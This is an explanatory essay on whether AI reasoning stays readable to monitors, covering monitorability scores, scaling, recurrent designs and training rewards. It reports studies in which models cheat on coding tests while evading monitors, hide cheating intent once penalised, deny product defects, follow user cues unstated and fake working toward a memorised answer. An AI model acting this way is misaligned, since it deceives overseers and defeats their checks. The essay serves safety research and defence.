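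The cost may also shrink as models become more capable. Small models may be bad at using written reasoning, while a more capable one can presumably explain itself better and can lose some accuracy and still do well. People also give stronger models harder problems. However much a model can do in one pass, some tasks will need more, and for those it still has to write something down. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another, so monitors improve along with the systems they observe.

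Neither argument shows how fast any of this happens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes, calls monitorability a promising but possibly fragile property and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. To do that, developers need a way to measure monitorability.

### Scoring a monitor

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Their score is

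g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest runs that it doesn't flag. A monitor with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 95% scores 0.76 (0.80 × 0.95). Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging every run scores 0.

The usual measures for classifiers, such as the F1 score, would be misleading here because models cheat at different rates. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cheating runs and 99% of honest ones. With 100 runs of each kind, its F1 score is 0.99. If a better-behaved model cheats in 100 runs out of 10,000, the same monitor raises 99 false alarms alongside its 99 correct ones, and F1 drops to 0.66 even though the reasoning is no harder to read. The product of the two accuracy rates is 0.98 in both cases.

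The researchers built 13 evaluations of three types. Some use tasks that the model can't complete honestly, such as a coding problem with an impossible running-time target. If the tests pass, the model must have tampered with them, and the monitor has to detect the tampering. Others use maths and physics problems that have only a few known routes to the answer. In one, the model has to work out the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres in its lifetime. Experts listed three ways to do this, and when a model gets the right answer, the monitor checks its working for any of them.

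The remaining type changes the prompt and tests whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. In the paper's example, a model guesses among four options and so picks option D 25% of the time. After a hint that the answer is D, it picks D 85% of the time. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the D answers, and a monitor that attributes at least 71% of them to the hint gets the full sensitivity score. The model in the example follows the hint in 80% of runs, so this threshold is lenient enough that a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get the full score. The leniency also varies with how often a model would have given the hinted answer anyway, which complicates comparisons between models of different ability.

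A monitor that read only the chain of thought was much better at detecting misbehaviour than one that saw only actions and final answers, except on tasks where the model's tools were broken and it could lie about having finished. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a lie takes no reasoning, so the chain of thought may contain no sign of it. If stronger models can do more in a single forward pass, more kinds of misbehaviour may be missing from the chain of thought.

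### The monitorability tax

To test the effect of size, the researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute, the computing used to learn from text, varied by two orders of magnitude. The larger models were deeper and wider. Every model then had reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI's summary, plots each model's monitorability against its average score on three tests of graduate science, competition maths and competitive programming. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, from brief working to long, so each model appears as a curve.

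The curves overlap along the horizontal axis, so a smaller model reasoning at length can match the score of a larger one reasoning briefly. At the same score, the smaller model was generally easier to monitor. The monitorability tax is what a developer gives up by choosing the smaller model. The figures below are invented, with compute in arbitrary units, but they follow the pattern OpenAI describes.

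| Option | Compute per token | Tokens | Total compute | Problems solved | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 70% | 0.50 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 73% | 0.55 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 70% | 0.75 |

The small model solves as many problems as the large model at low effort but uses twice the compute, which is a tax of 100% in Leike's unit. If both models are instead given 20,000 units of compute, the small model's solve rate is 3 points lower and its monitorability is 0.20 higher. OpenAI marks both comparisons on its plot and describes the second as a slight reduction in capability for far more monitorability.

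Users might mind the delay more than the compute. If the small model writes tokens three times as fast as the large one, its 20,000 tokens still take nearly seven times as long as the large model's 1,000. OpenAI says it did not consider the delay.

Substituting a smaller model also works only where its performance curve overlaps with the larger model's. A developer who wants the highest achievable score has to run the largest model at full effort, because no smaller model can match it. So the study measures what developers give up for monitorability in routine work, but not in the most capable systems, which people most want to monitor.

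The result also doesn't quite show that size makes reasoning harder to read. The smaller model matched the larger one's score by writing more, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, so some of the difference is due to length. The plot compares models at equal capability, so a large model reasoning at length may be as monitorable as a small one doing the same.

The medium-sized model was well off the trend, and because OpenAI trained each size only once, it is unclear whether that was chance. The capability tests were close to the tasks used in training, so the trade-off might look worse on unfamiliar work. All the monitors in the study were OpenAI models, and other OpenAI models may be easier for them to read.

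Some ways of improving monitorability take less compute. The researchers asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had used a hint, and gave the monitor the resulting reasoning. This improved monitorability, particularly when the original reasoning was short. A developer can question the model only about suspicious answers, so not every query needs the extra compute. Giving a weak monitor more time to reason also helped, especially when it could see the chain of thought.

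### More reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also makes models more capable, and the December 2025 results on it are more encouraging. Guan and colleagues measured the monitorability of two frontier models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at successive points in training. Monitorability rose early in both runs and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex Max run. It largely rose and fell with the number of tokens the models used for reasoning.

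For o3, scores fell on three of the simpler evaluations. In two of these, the model had begun to reason more briefly. In the third, which tests whether a model deliberately underperforms, the prompt had almost stopped affecting its behaviour, so the score was mostly noise. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a filter for such cases. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning does no material harm at the current scale, but warn that two runs are little evidence and that much larger runs could give different results.

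In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied why monitorability would rise when nothing in the training rewards it. They trained two small open models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on varying material. The method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The instruction-following tasks in the table test whether a model obeys the constraints in its prompt. Gains are in g-mean², averaged over both models and over tests in science, code and general knowledge.

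| Training material | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The gain depended heavily on the material. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science alone made it slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder on code. The early gains are probably somewhat inflated, because each is the highest score from the first 300 steps, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. That could explain much of the 0.06 gain for science, but probably not much of the 0.17 gain.

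The correlation between monitorability and capability was weak, and its sign varied between models and subjects. For the smaller model it was positive in maths and often negative elsewhere, while for the larger model it was negative in maths and positive in code. Training on instruction following alone produced some of the largest gains in monitorability but, unlike the other training, didn't generally raise task scores. Allowing longer reasoning during training sometimes raised performance while reducing the gain in monitorability.

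This is evidence against any simple rule that more capable models are always harder, or always easier, to read. It also suggests that training can make models easier to read, since adding instruction-following tasks after 600 steps of other training raised the smaller model's best score from 0.42 to 0.57 and the larger one's from 0.54 to 0.64. But Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and closer attention to the prompt. Most of their tests plant a hint in the prompt and ask whether the monitor can see its influence. A model that attends more to its prompt might simply mention the hint more often, so it is less certain whether other kinds of reasoning became easier to follow.

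The larger model had the higher best score for every mix of training material where the paper reports one, for example 0.63 against 0.50 when training on everything. OpenAI found the opposite at matched capability. However, the two models differ in origin as well as size, and models below a few billion parameters may not yet use their chain of thought properly.

Developers can also train for monitorability directly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The reward doesn't require a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. They tested this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through other training, in one case because that training compressed it. Monitorability improved in all three, so a decline isn't necessarily permanent.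 Developers would still want to know how this training affects task scores as models get larger, since any loss would be the legibility tax in its original sense.

### Better prediction and unwritten reasoning

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text. Developers measure how well it does this by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

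N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If p were always 1/8, the perplexity would be 8, as if the model were picking at random from eight candidates each time. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 would be perfect. Companies have spent years and a great deal of money lowering it.

To predict text well, a model has to do some arithmetic and inference that the text leaves out. For example, to give "11:05" a high probability in the sentence "The train left at 9:40, took 85 minutes and arrived at 11:05," the model has to do the sum in its activations before it writes the time. Training a model to predict such sentences better is therefore also, in effect, training it to calculate without showing any working. This is one plausible reason to expect a link between perplexity and no-CoT capability, which is how hard a task a model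 can do without writing any reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes also improved this ability. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, a model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. Based on both measures, the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

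That is more pessimistic than the company's conclusions eleven months earlier, but the two studies measured different things. The earlier one tested how well monitors read the reasoning that models wrote, while the later one examined what models could do if they wrote less or wrote something else. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. The difference between proxy and monitorability matters particularly for no-CoT capability, because a model may keep writing steps it could skip, especially if training has never penalised length.

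Controllability is also an imperfect guide to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across twelve models. The ability to suppress something in the chain of thought sometimes went with lower monitorability, but the ability to add something or change the style mostly went with higher monitorability. An average over all three kinds of control could therefore rise while models became easier to monitor.

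Other people have since gathered more evidence about perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that improvements in perplexity consistently make models more capable without a chain of thought, and calls on all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models. *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of that post, estimates that an internal OpenAI model can do, without any visible reasoning, tasks that take a person 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50 minutes. If the trend continued, the figure would reach an hour in 2027. The summary's figures call for some caution.

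No-CoT ability is hard to measure because outsiders can't always switch a model's reasoning off. According to Barlark, draganover's analysis excluded Claude models that reasoned on more than 10% of the questions anyway. It also marked any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, which would make a model seem less able than it is. The correlation itself could have another explanation. Larger models trained on more data have lower perplexity and are better at nearly everything, so no-CoT ability could be rising with general ability. This makes little difference to a developer deciding whether to build the next model, since the two increase together either way, but it would matter to someone hoping to slow one without the other.

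Suppose a model's limit without written reasoning rises from 5 minutes to 25, while its limit with written reasoning rises from one hour to ten. The ratio between the two limits has doubled from 12 to 24, so in that sense the model depends more on its chain of thought than before. This may reassure someone who fears a long and elaborate plot, but not someone who fears a lie about a failed test, which takes far less than 25 minutes of thought and probably less than 5.

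Some evidence doesn't depend on these proxies alone. The AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make models monitorable in its pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Lindsey's remark that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning also suggests that models are becoming harder to monitor. None of this evidence measures what reversing the trend would cost a developer.

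### GPT-6 Astra

The advantage of less legible designs became a subject of public debate in September 2026. Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, which would make it a looped model. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that looping is commercially attractive because it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Marchenko and colleagues' experiments partly support this, since their looped model nearly matched a larger one on maths while using less memory. The fear is that a model that computes more per token has less need to write notes that people can read.

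Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and did not deny that the model used recurrence.

Depth here means the number of operations a model must do one after another to produce a token. In a hypothetical 40-layer model whose middle 20 layers run three times each, a token passes through 10 + 60 + 10 = 80 layers, twice the original depth. GPT-4, from 2023, couldn't get far in a single pass, which is part of the reason later models needed long chains of thought. If Astra can do at most twice as many operations in a row, it should still have to write down much of its working on hard problems.

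This is a reasonable reply to the charge that Astra has stopped reasoning in words, but it is weaker as evidence that little has changed. Depth limits how many steps a model can take in a row, but how much it accomplishes in those steps also depends on what it has learned, so two models of equal depth can differ greatly in what they can do without writing out their reasoning. In its own study two months later, OpenAI found that better text prediction raises this no-CoT capability.

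OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of earlier models. Its section on monitorability includes an external evaluation by the AI Security Institute. The cause is disputed. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, examined whether recurrence caused the decline. He found no evidence that it did, according to the summary in 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, which introduces a Chinese translation. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and corrects itself less often, so it needs less written reasoning. Nobody accused Sol, a model from OpenAI's previous generation, of hiding its thoughts, although Luna, from the same generation, used 80% more tokens to reach similar performance.

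Raschka is surely right that a short chain of thought can be complete. But if Astra's chain of thought had lost only its dead ends, a monitor should be able to follow the rest about as well as before, except for anything the dead ends revealed. Researchers could test this by comparing Astra with an older model on problems that both solve at the first attempt. If steps that lead to the answer are missing too, Astra has stopped writing down steps that it used to include.

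Astra also seems to reason better without a written chain of thought (no-CoT) than its perplexity would predict. Barlark reports that when draganover fitted the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT ability to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about 8 above on another. OpenAI's own line looks smoother because the company included Astra when fitting it. Something other than perplexity therefore seems to have raised Astra's no-CoT ability, and recurrence is an obvious candidate. But OpenAI may have changed the training data and much else at the same time, and the deviations are less precise than they sound because the line was fitted to a modest number of models.

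Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor whatever the cause, so the cause hardly matters to someone monitoring it, but it does matter for predicting what other developers will do. If the decline comes from general competence, every company will encounter it without choosing to. If it comes from recurrence, OpenAI gained performance through a choice that rivals can copy and will be under pressure to copy. Measuring that gain would require training an otherwise identical model without recurrence and subtracting its score from Astra's.

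Hashim reports that some critics think a company should never trade monitorability for performance, however small the effect, because the first to do so weakens the norm for everyone. Pachocki shares at least the worry about competition, and said he wanted to avoid a race into unmonitorability set off by confused reporting. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Under a European Union code of practice, developers file that report with the AI Office. Filings would at least let outsiders see how much monitorability changed from one model to the next, but disclosure alone does not change the commercial incentive.

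### What a direct test would need

All this is fairly good evidence that models are becoming harder to monitor when nothing is done to keep them readable, and weaker evidence that developers gain from designs that speed up this trend. It provides little evidence about whether the legibility tax is rising. Finding that out requires applying the same legibility requirement to models of different sizes.

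Qi and colleagues came close to testing this, though it wasn't their aim. The models they made reason in the user's language included three from one family, DeepSeek's R1-Distill. The table shows how much accuracy each of the three lost, averaged over eleven languages.

| Size | Lost on competition maths | Share of correct answers | Lost on graduate science | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
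| 7 billion | 9.1 points | 52% | 6.3 points | 25% |
| 14 billion | 12.8 points | 47% | 11.4 points | 28% |
| 32 billion | 8.5 points | 33% | 6.9 points | 17% |

The loss in accuracy, measured in percentage points, rises and then falls as models get larger. As a share of the answers a model would otherwise get right, the loss is smallest for the largest model on both tests. If anything, this suggests that the loss shrinks as models become more capable, but larger models may just know more Telugu, and none of these models had been trained under the requirement.

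In Fan and colleagues' tests on school maths, the advantage of a less legible design disappeared as models grew. Their latent method did slightly better than written reasoning in the smallest of three models and slightly worse in the larger two. Other work suggests that other kinds of legibility become harder to maintain as models grow. Jose found that larger models with the same type of training tended to write illegible text more often, and Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep their weight-sparse networks readable at larger sizes.

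A proper test would use a family of models like the one OpenAI trained in 2025 and, at each size, do the pair of training runs that would measure the tax in a single model. Both runs in a pair would use the same compute, and the weaker reader would require the same level of legibility at every size. Each run would be done three times to guard against another unexplained result like the medium-sized model's, so five sizes would take 30 training runs. A third set of runs, with a looped design and the same training compute, would measure the advantage of the less legible design on the same scale.

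If the reader stays the same while the models improve, the tax could rise just because the stronger models' solutions use ideas the reader has never encountered. If the reader improves in step with the models, the test is closer to how companies use monitors today, but it no longer shows whether a person could follow the reasoning. The tasks would also have to get harder, because once both versions of a large model solve 99% of the problems, the tax in points is zero regardless of the requirement's effect, and any remaining tax is visible only in the number of tokens.

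## Does the readable signal report what the system is computing?

A low legibility tax is worth accepting only if the text matches what the model is doing. Suppose a developer gives up one point of accuracy so that people can follow a model's reasoning, but a monitor that reads the reasoning catches no more cheating than one that sees only the answers. The developer has lost accuracy without getting better at detecting cheating, and may get worse at it if the clear prose makes people check less carefully.

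In other legible systems, too, the readable signal may not report what the system is computing. A concept bottleneck's score for "red wing" can carry information about something else, and Kim and Lee count a translator as faithful if it ends with the solver's answer. Most of the recent evidence is about chains of thought.

Bakker and Anwar cite a case from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.5. On a competition maths problem, the model derived the fraction 27903/32768 and then wrote that 27903 + 32768 = 237. The correct sum is 60,671, but 237 was the benchmark's correct answer, and Anthropic suspects that the model had memorised it. The working is readable because anyone can follow each line, but it isn't faithful, since the answer didn't come from the addition. It is still useful to a monitor looking for memorised answers, because the false sum suggests that the model already had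 the answer.

### Planting a hint

A common test of faithfulness plants a hint in the prompt and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) adapts this test to models that use tools. It gave 15 open-weight models 5,000 prompts containing hints about what the user would like to hear. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the hint reveals the user's politics. The hint appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It either summarised the user's preference or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails.

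The researchers kept only the cases in which the same model took no firm side without the cue. An AI judge read each chain of thought, without the answer, and decided whether it stated an intention to suit the user. The measure is

stated rate = (answers that follow the cue after reasoning that states the intention) / (all answers that follow the cue)

All 15 models had a lower stated rate when the cue came from a tool instead of a user message, and also when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Averaged over the models, 43% to 58% of answers followed the cue in every condition, so the models weren't simply ignoring the tool results. Out of all the cases with a cue, every model followed it without stating the intention more often when it came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would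 monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 0.07.

A second judge, from another company, gave higher rates for every model but found the same pattern. A test that puts every hint in the user's message will therefore overstate how open a model is when it works through someone's inbox. These results don't show that the models were hiding anything. A model might slant its answer without making a separate decision that it could report, though that doesn't help the monitor.

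### Changing the reasoning

Hint tests show what a chain of thought leaves out. Researchers test whether the steps it includes matter by changing one and checking whether the answer changes.

Jia and Mu (2026, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*) took problems that the open model Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, planted an error in one step of each solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The error reached the final answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Because the types of error differed between these tests, they also compared numerical errors alone, which reached the answer in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic from the harder set. They conclude that written steps are mostly decorative on problems that are easy for the model and start to matter on hard ones.

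If researchers insert an error into a model's written reasoning and the final answer is still right, that is only weak evidence that the model wasn't using the original step. The model still has the question, so it may redo a sum that looks wrong. It would then reach the right answer even if it had been relying on the original step.

Editing a written step can also exaggerate how much it matters, because the model may just follow the new text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested for this with chains of lookups among made-up names, where they could work out the answer a changed step should produce. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, editing the step produced that answer 88.2% of the time. They then left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at that step with ones from a run in which the step had come out differently. This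 produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations at a random position.

Part of that gap may come from the method, since replacing the activations of the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time. Still, most of the written steps fed into the answer. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the figure fell from 68% for two lookups to 30% for six. Jia and Mu found the opposite pattern, so we can't assume that harder problems make the written steps matter more.

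Some reasoning steps come too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop writing. Stopping them at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance. This saves compute, but it could also cut text that a monitor needed.

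*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) compares how important each step in a chain of thought looks with how important it is. Bakker and Anwar applied their method to GPT-OSS-120B on graduate science questions. At intervals through each chain, they had the model finish from that point many times, and they looked for stretches of text that changed the chance of reaching the chain's eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only 42% of the chains contained such a stretch. A chain would have none if it moved the model towards its answer very gradually, or if the model could answer the question immediately.

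### Predicting what the model will do

A monitor can work despite some unfaithful steps if it can still predict the behaviour it is meant to detect. Bakker and Anwar tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and a set of harmful requests called HarmBench. Two monitor models read the request and part of the chain of thought, then predicted whether the response would be safe. The better one had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) of 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

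A simple classifier that read the model's activations at the same points scored 71%. The activations therefore seem to contain information about the coming response that the monitors didn't get from the words. The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because it had learned from labelled examples and the monitors hadn't.

### When the task needs written working

Many of these failures occur on tasks that a model could do without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues argue that on harder tasks, the text must carry part of the computation. A model can do only so much computation before it writes a token, so if a task takes more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. An explanation made up afterwards couldn't serve that purpose. If they are right,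 a monitor should be able to see any plan too complicated for the model to carry out in its activations. In their experiments, monitoring was close to perfect when the task required a chain of thought.

But text can carry a computation without showing what a monitor is looking for. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, February 2026) makes this point formally. If a model needs its chain of thought, the text must contain some information about the output, but that information may be unrelated to the property the monitor is checking for.

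In October, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues demonstrated in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) that a model's written reasoning can omit a factor that affects its answer, even when the model needs written steps to reach that answer. In their example, a model has to convert laboratory values into familiar units before it can diagnose a patient. It needs to write out the conversion, but the patient's age can then change the diagnosis without the model mentioning it.

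To measure this, they removed one fact from the prompt and compared how often the model still gave the right diagnosis:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the probability of a right answer with the fact in the prompt, and p₀ is the probability without it. R is the smallest share of right answers that the fact could have influenced, as in Guan and colleagues' calculation for hints. The monitorability score is the share of right answers whose reasoning actively uses the fact, divided by R and capped at 1. To ensure the chain of thought was necessary, the researchers counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without it.

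In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of its correct answers, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the model almost never gave either as a reason.

The researchers tested whether the model used these facts only after writing out its reasoning. They held that reasoning fixed and inserted each fact only once the model had settled on an answer. The patient's sex then had about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine field about 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the written reasoning, which the facts changed without the model naming them.

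This refutes the simplest form of the necessity argument, but all the behaviours were harmless and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. The score also relies on the assumption that a fact is a main reason for an answer if it raises the answer's probability by more than 8 percentage points. A model that listed every fact as important would score perfectly. The influence of a single fact is also probably among the easiest to leave unwritten. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for, as it might when planning a long sabotage, but they didn't test this.

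### Rewarding informative reasoning

If chains of thought don't reliably report what a model is doing, developers could train them to. The difficulty is that developers often can't know in advance which behaviours a monitor will have to detect. Anwar and colleagues therefore reward reasoning for being informative about the output in general. Their measure is mutual information, which is how much reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals:

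I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought, O is the output and H is the remaining uncertainty. In training, the model answers each prompt several times, and each chain of thought earns

reward = (1 / length of output) · log [ P(output after its own chain) / average P(output after each chain) ]

Suppose a model writes four chains of thought for a coding problem, each followed by a program. The first program has a probability of 0.8 given its own chain, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given the others. The average of the four probabilities is 0.3, so the first chain's score is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. A chain of vague remarks that could have come before any of the four programs would score close to zero.

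The model supplies these probabilities, so a code that only the model can read would also get a high reward. Anwar and colleagues looked for such codes by rewarding a small model both for solving equations and for convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong. They added the mutual-information reward in five runs. In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor. In three, it left out steps or wrote mistakes that it then ignored. In the fifth, it wrote text that the monitor couldn't decode. That run had by far the highest mutual information, but the model could no longer solve the equations.

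Bakker and Anwar's training stage, from October, uses this reward but doesn't reward correct answers. It concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of the chains. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, to discourage it from inventing a new code. They tried to repair three damaged models. One had learned to reason briefly, and another had learned to cheat on coding tests while evading a monitor. The third had trained on invented documents that taught it to deny product defects to customers and then described a monitor that would look for such denials.

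| Model | Measure | Before the new training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief reasoner | AI judge's rating of clarity and completeness, out of 4 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Coding cheat | Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding cheat | Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Defect denier | Denials of real defects | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Defect denier | Denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

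The brief reasoner's rating was 3.79 before it learned to be brief, so the training recovered 56% of the lost rating while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. Across three benchmarks and several settings, recovery ranged from 12% to 79%, which falls short of the "most or all" claimed in the paper's abstract.

The other two models changed their behaviour as well as their reasoning. When the researchers gave the original coding model the retrained model's chains of thought, it wrote correct programs 48% of the time, compared with 12% when it used its own. Much of the improvement therefore came from reasoning that led to honest solutions, and less from open admissions of cheating. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating.

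Bakker and Anwar also trained an undamaged GPT-OSS-120B, which shows the drawbacks of the training most clearly. With the looser of two limits on how far the model could change, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on graduate science and rose by 0.4 on general knowledge and 2.9 on competition maths. But its reasoning became 26% to 44% longer, so the main drawback was extra compute rather than lower accuracy. With the tighter limit, its reasoning became only 5% to 9% longer.

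The benefit for an undamaged model is harder to judge. The rating on graduate science rose only from 3.79 to 3.84, and it measures whether the text is clear and complete, so an unfaithful explanation can still score well. The share of chains with a stretch that clearly affected the answer rose from 42% to 46%, well within the margin of error. Prediction improved more, with the better monitor's balanced accuracy rising from 64% to 75% on the harmful requests and by about 5 points on two similar sets.

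The February study gives more reason to worry about accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B scored 81.6% on graduate science after training with the mutual-information reward and 91.4% after training with a reward for correct answers. That gap disappeared when the prompt explained how the mutual-information reward worked and how to exploit it (90.0% against 89.8%), so informative reasoning may not cause a lasting loss of accuracy. However, an 8-billion-parameter model also lost accuracy on maths, and the reward took more tuning to work at all.

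### Leaving the reasoning alone

The main objection to all such training is that a model may learn to write whatever earns the reward while its real reasons stay the same. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported this result in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They penalised a coding model when its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. With more training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in its chain of thought.

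Researchers have proposed that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought and keep it for monitoring. OpenAI compares the chain of thought to private thinking. If training never penalises what a model writes there, it creates no pressure to disguise it. The text also remains an independent check because the model hasn't been trained to make it look good.

This restraint has a cost of its own:

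cost of restraint = P(training on answers and reasoning) − P(training on answers alone)

Baker and colleagues called this a monitorability tax. It is hard to measure because the developer never trains the model needed for comparison. OpenAI later used the same term for the extra compute needed to run a smaller, more readable model.

Existing experiments give some idea of how much a developer gives up by not rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor or for being brief. In Anwar and colleagues' coding task, adding a reward for satisfying the monitor reduced cheating for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, after which the model learned to evade the monitor and the cheating returned. A developer who left out that reward would have given up only a temporary gain, but one who doesn't reward brevity gives up more. Bakker and Anwar's brief reasoner used 70% fewer tokens on graduate science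 and 66% fewer on general knowledge, though its accuracy also fell by 6 and 3 points. For a company that pays for every token, giving up those savings may well be the larger loss.

Strict restraint would also rule out rewards that make reasoning easier to read, such as DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language. And it may not be enough to keep the reasoning faithful to what the model is computing. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways in which training on outputs alone can affect the reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The paper's two remedies improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training, so at least some protection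 appears possible without reducing performance.

The mutual-information reward doesn't involve a monitor, but it puts pressure on the chain of thought, so it departs from a strict policy of applying none. Bakker and Anwar checked whether training with this reward had made the brief reasoner better at following instructions about what to write in its reasoning, a skill that could help a model conceal things. They found no meaningful increase after accounting for length. They haven't yet tested whether the gains from the reward survive further training, especially training that rewards the model for evading a monitor.
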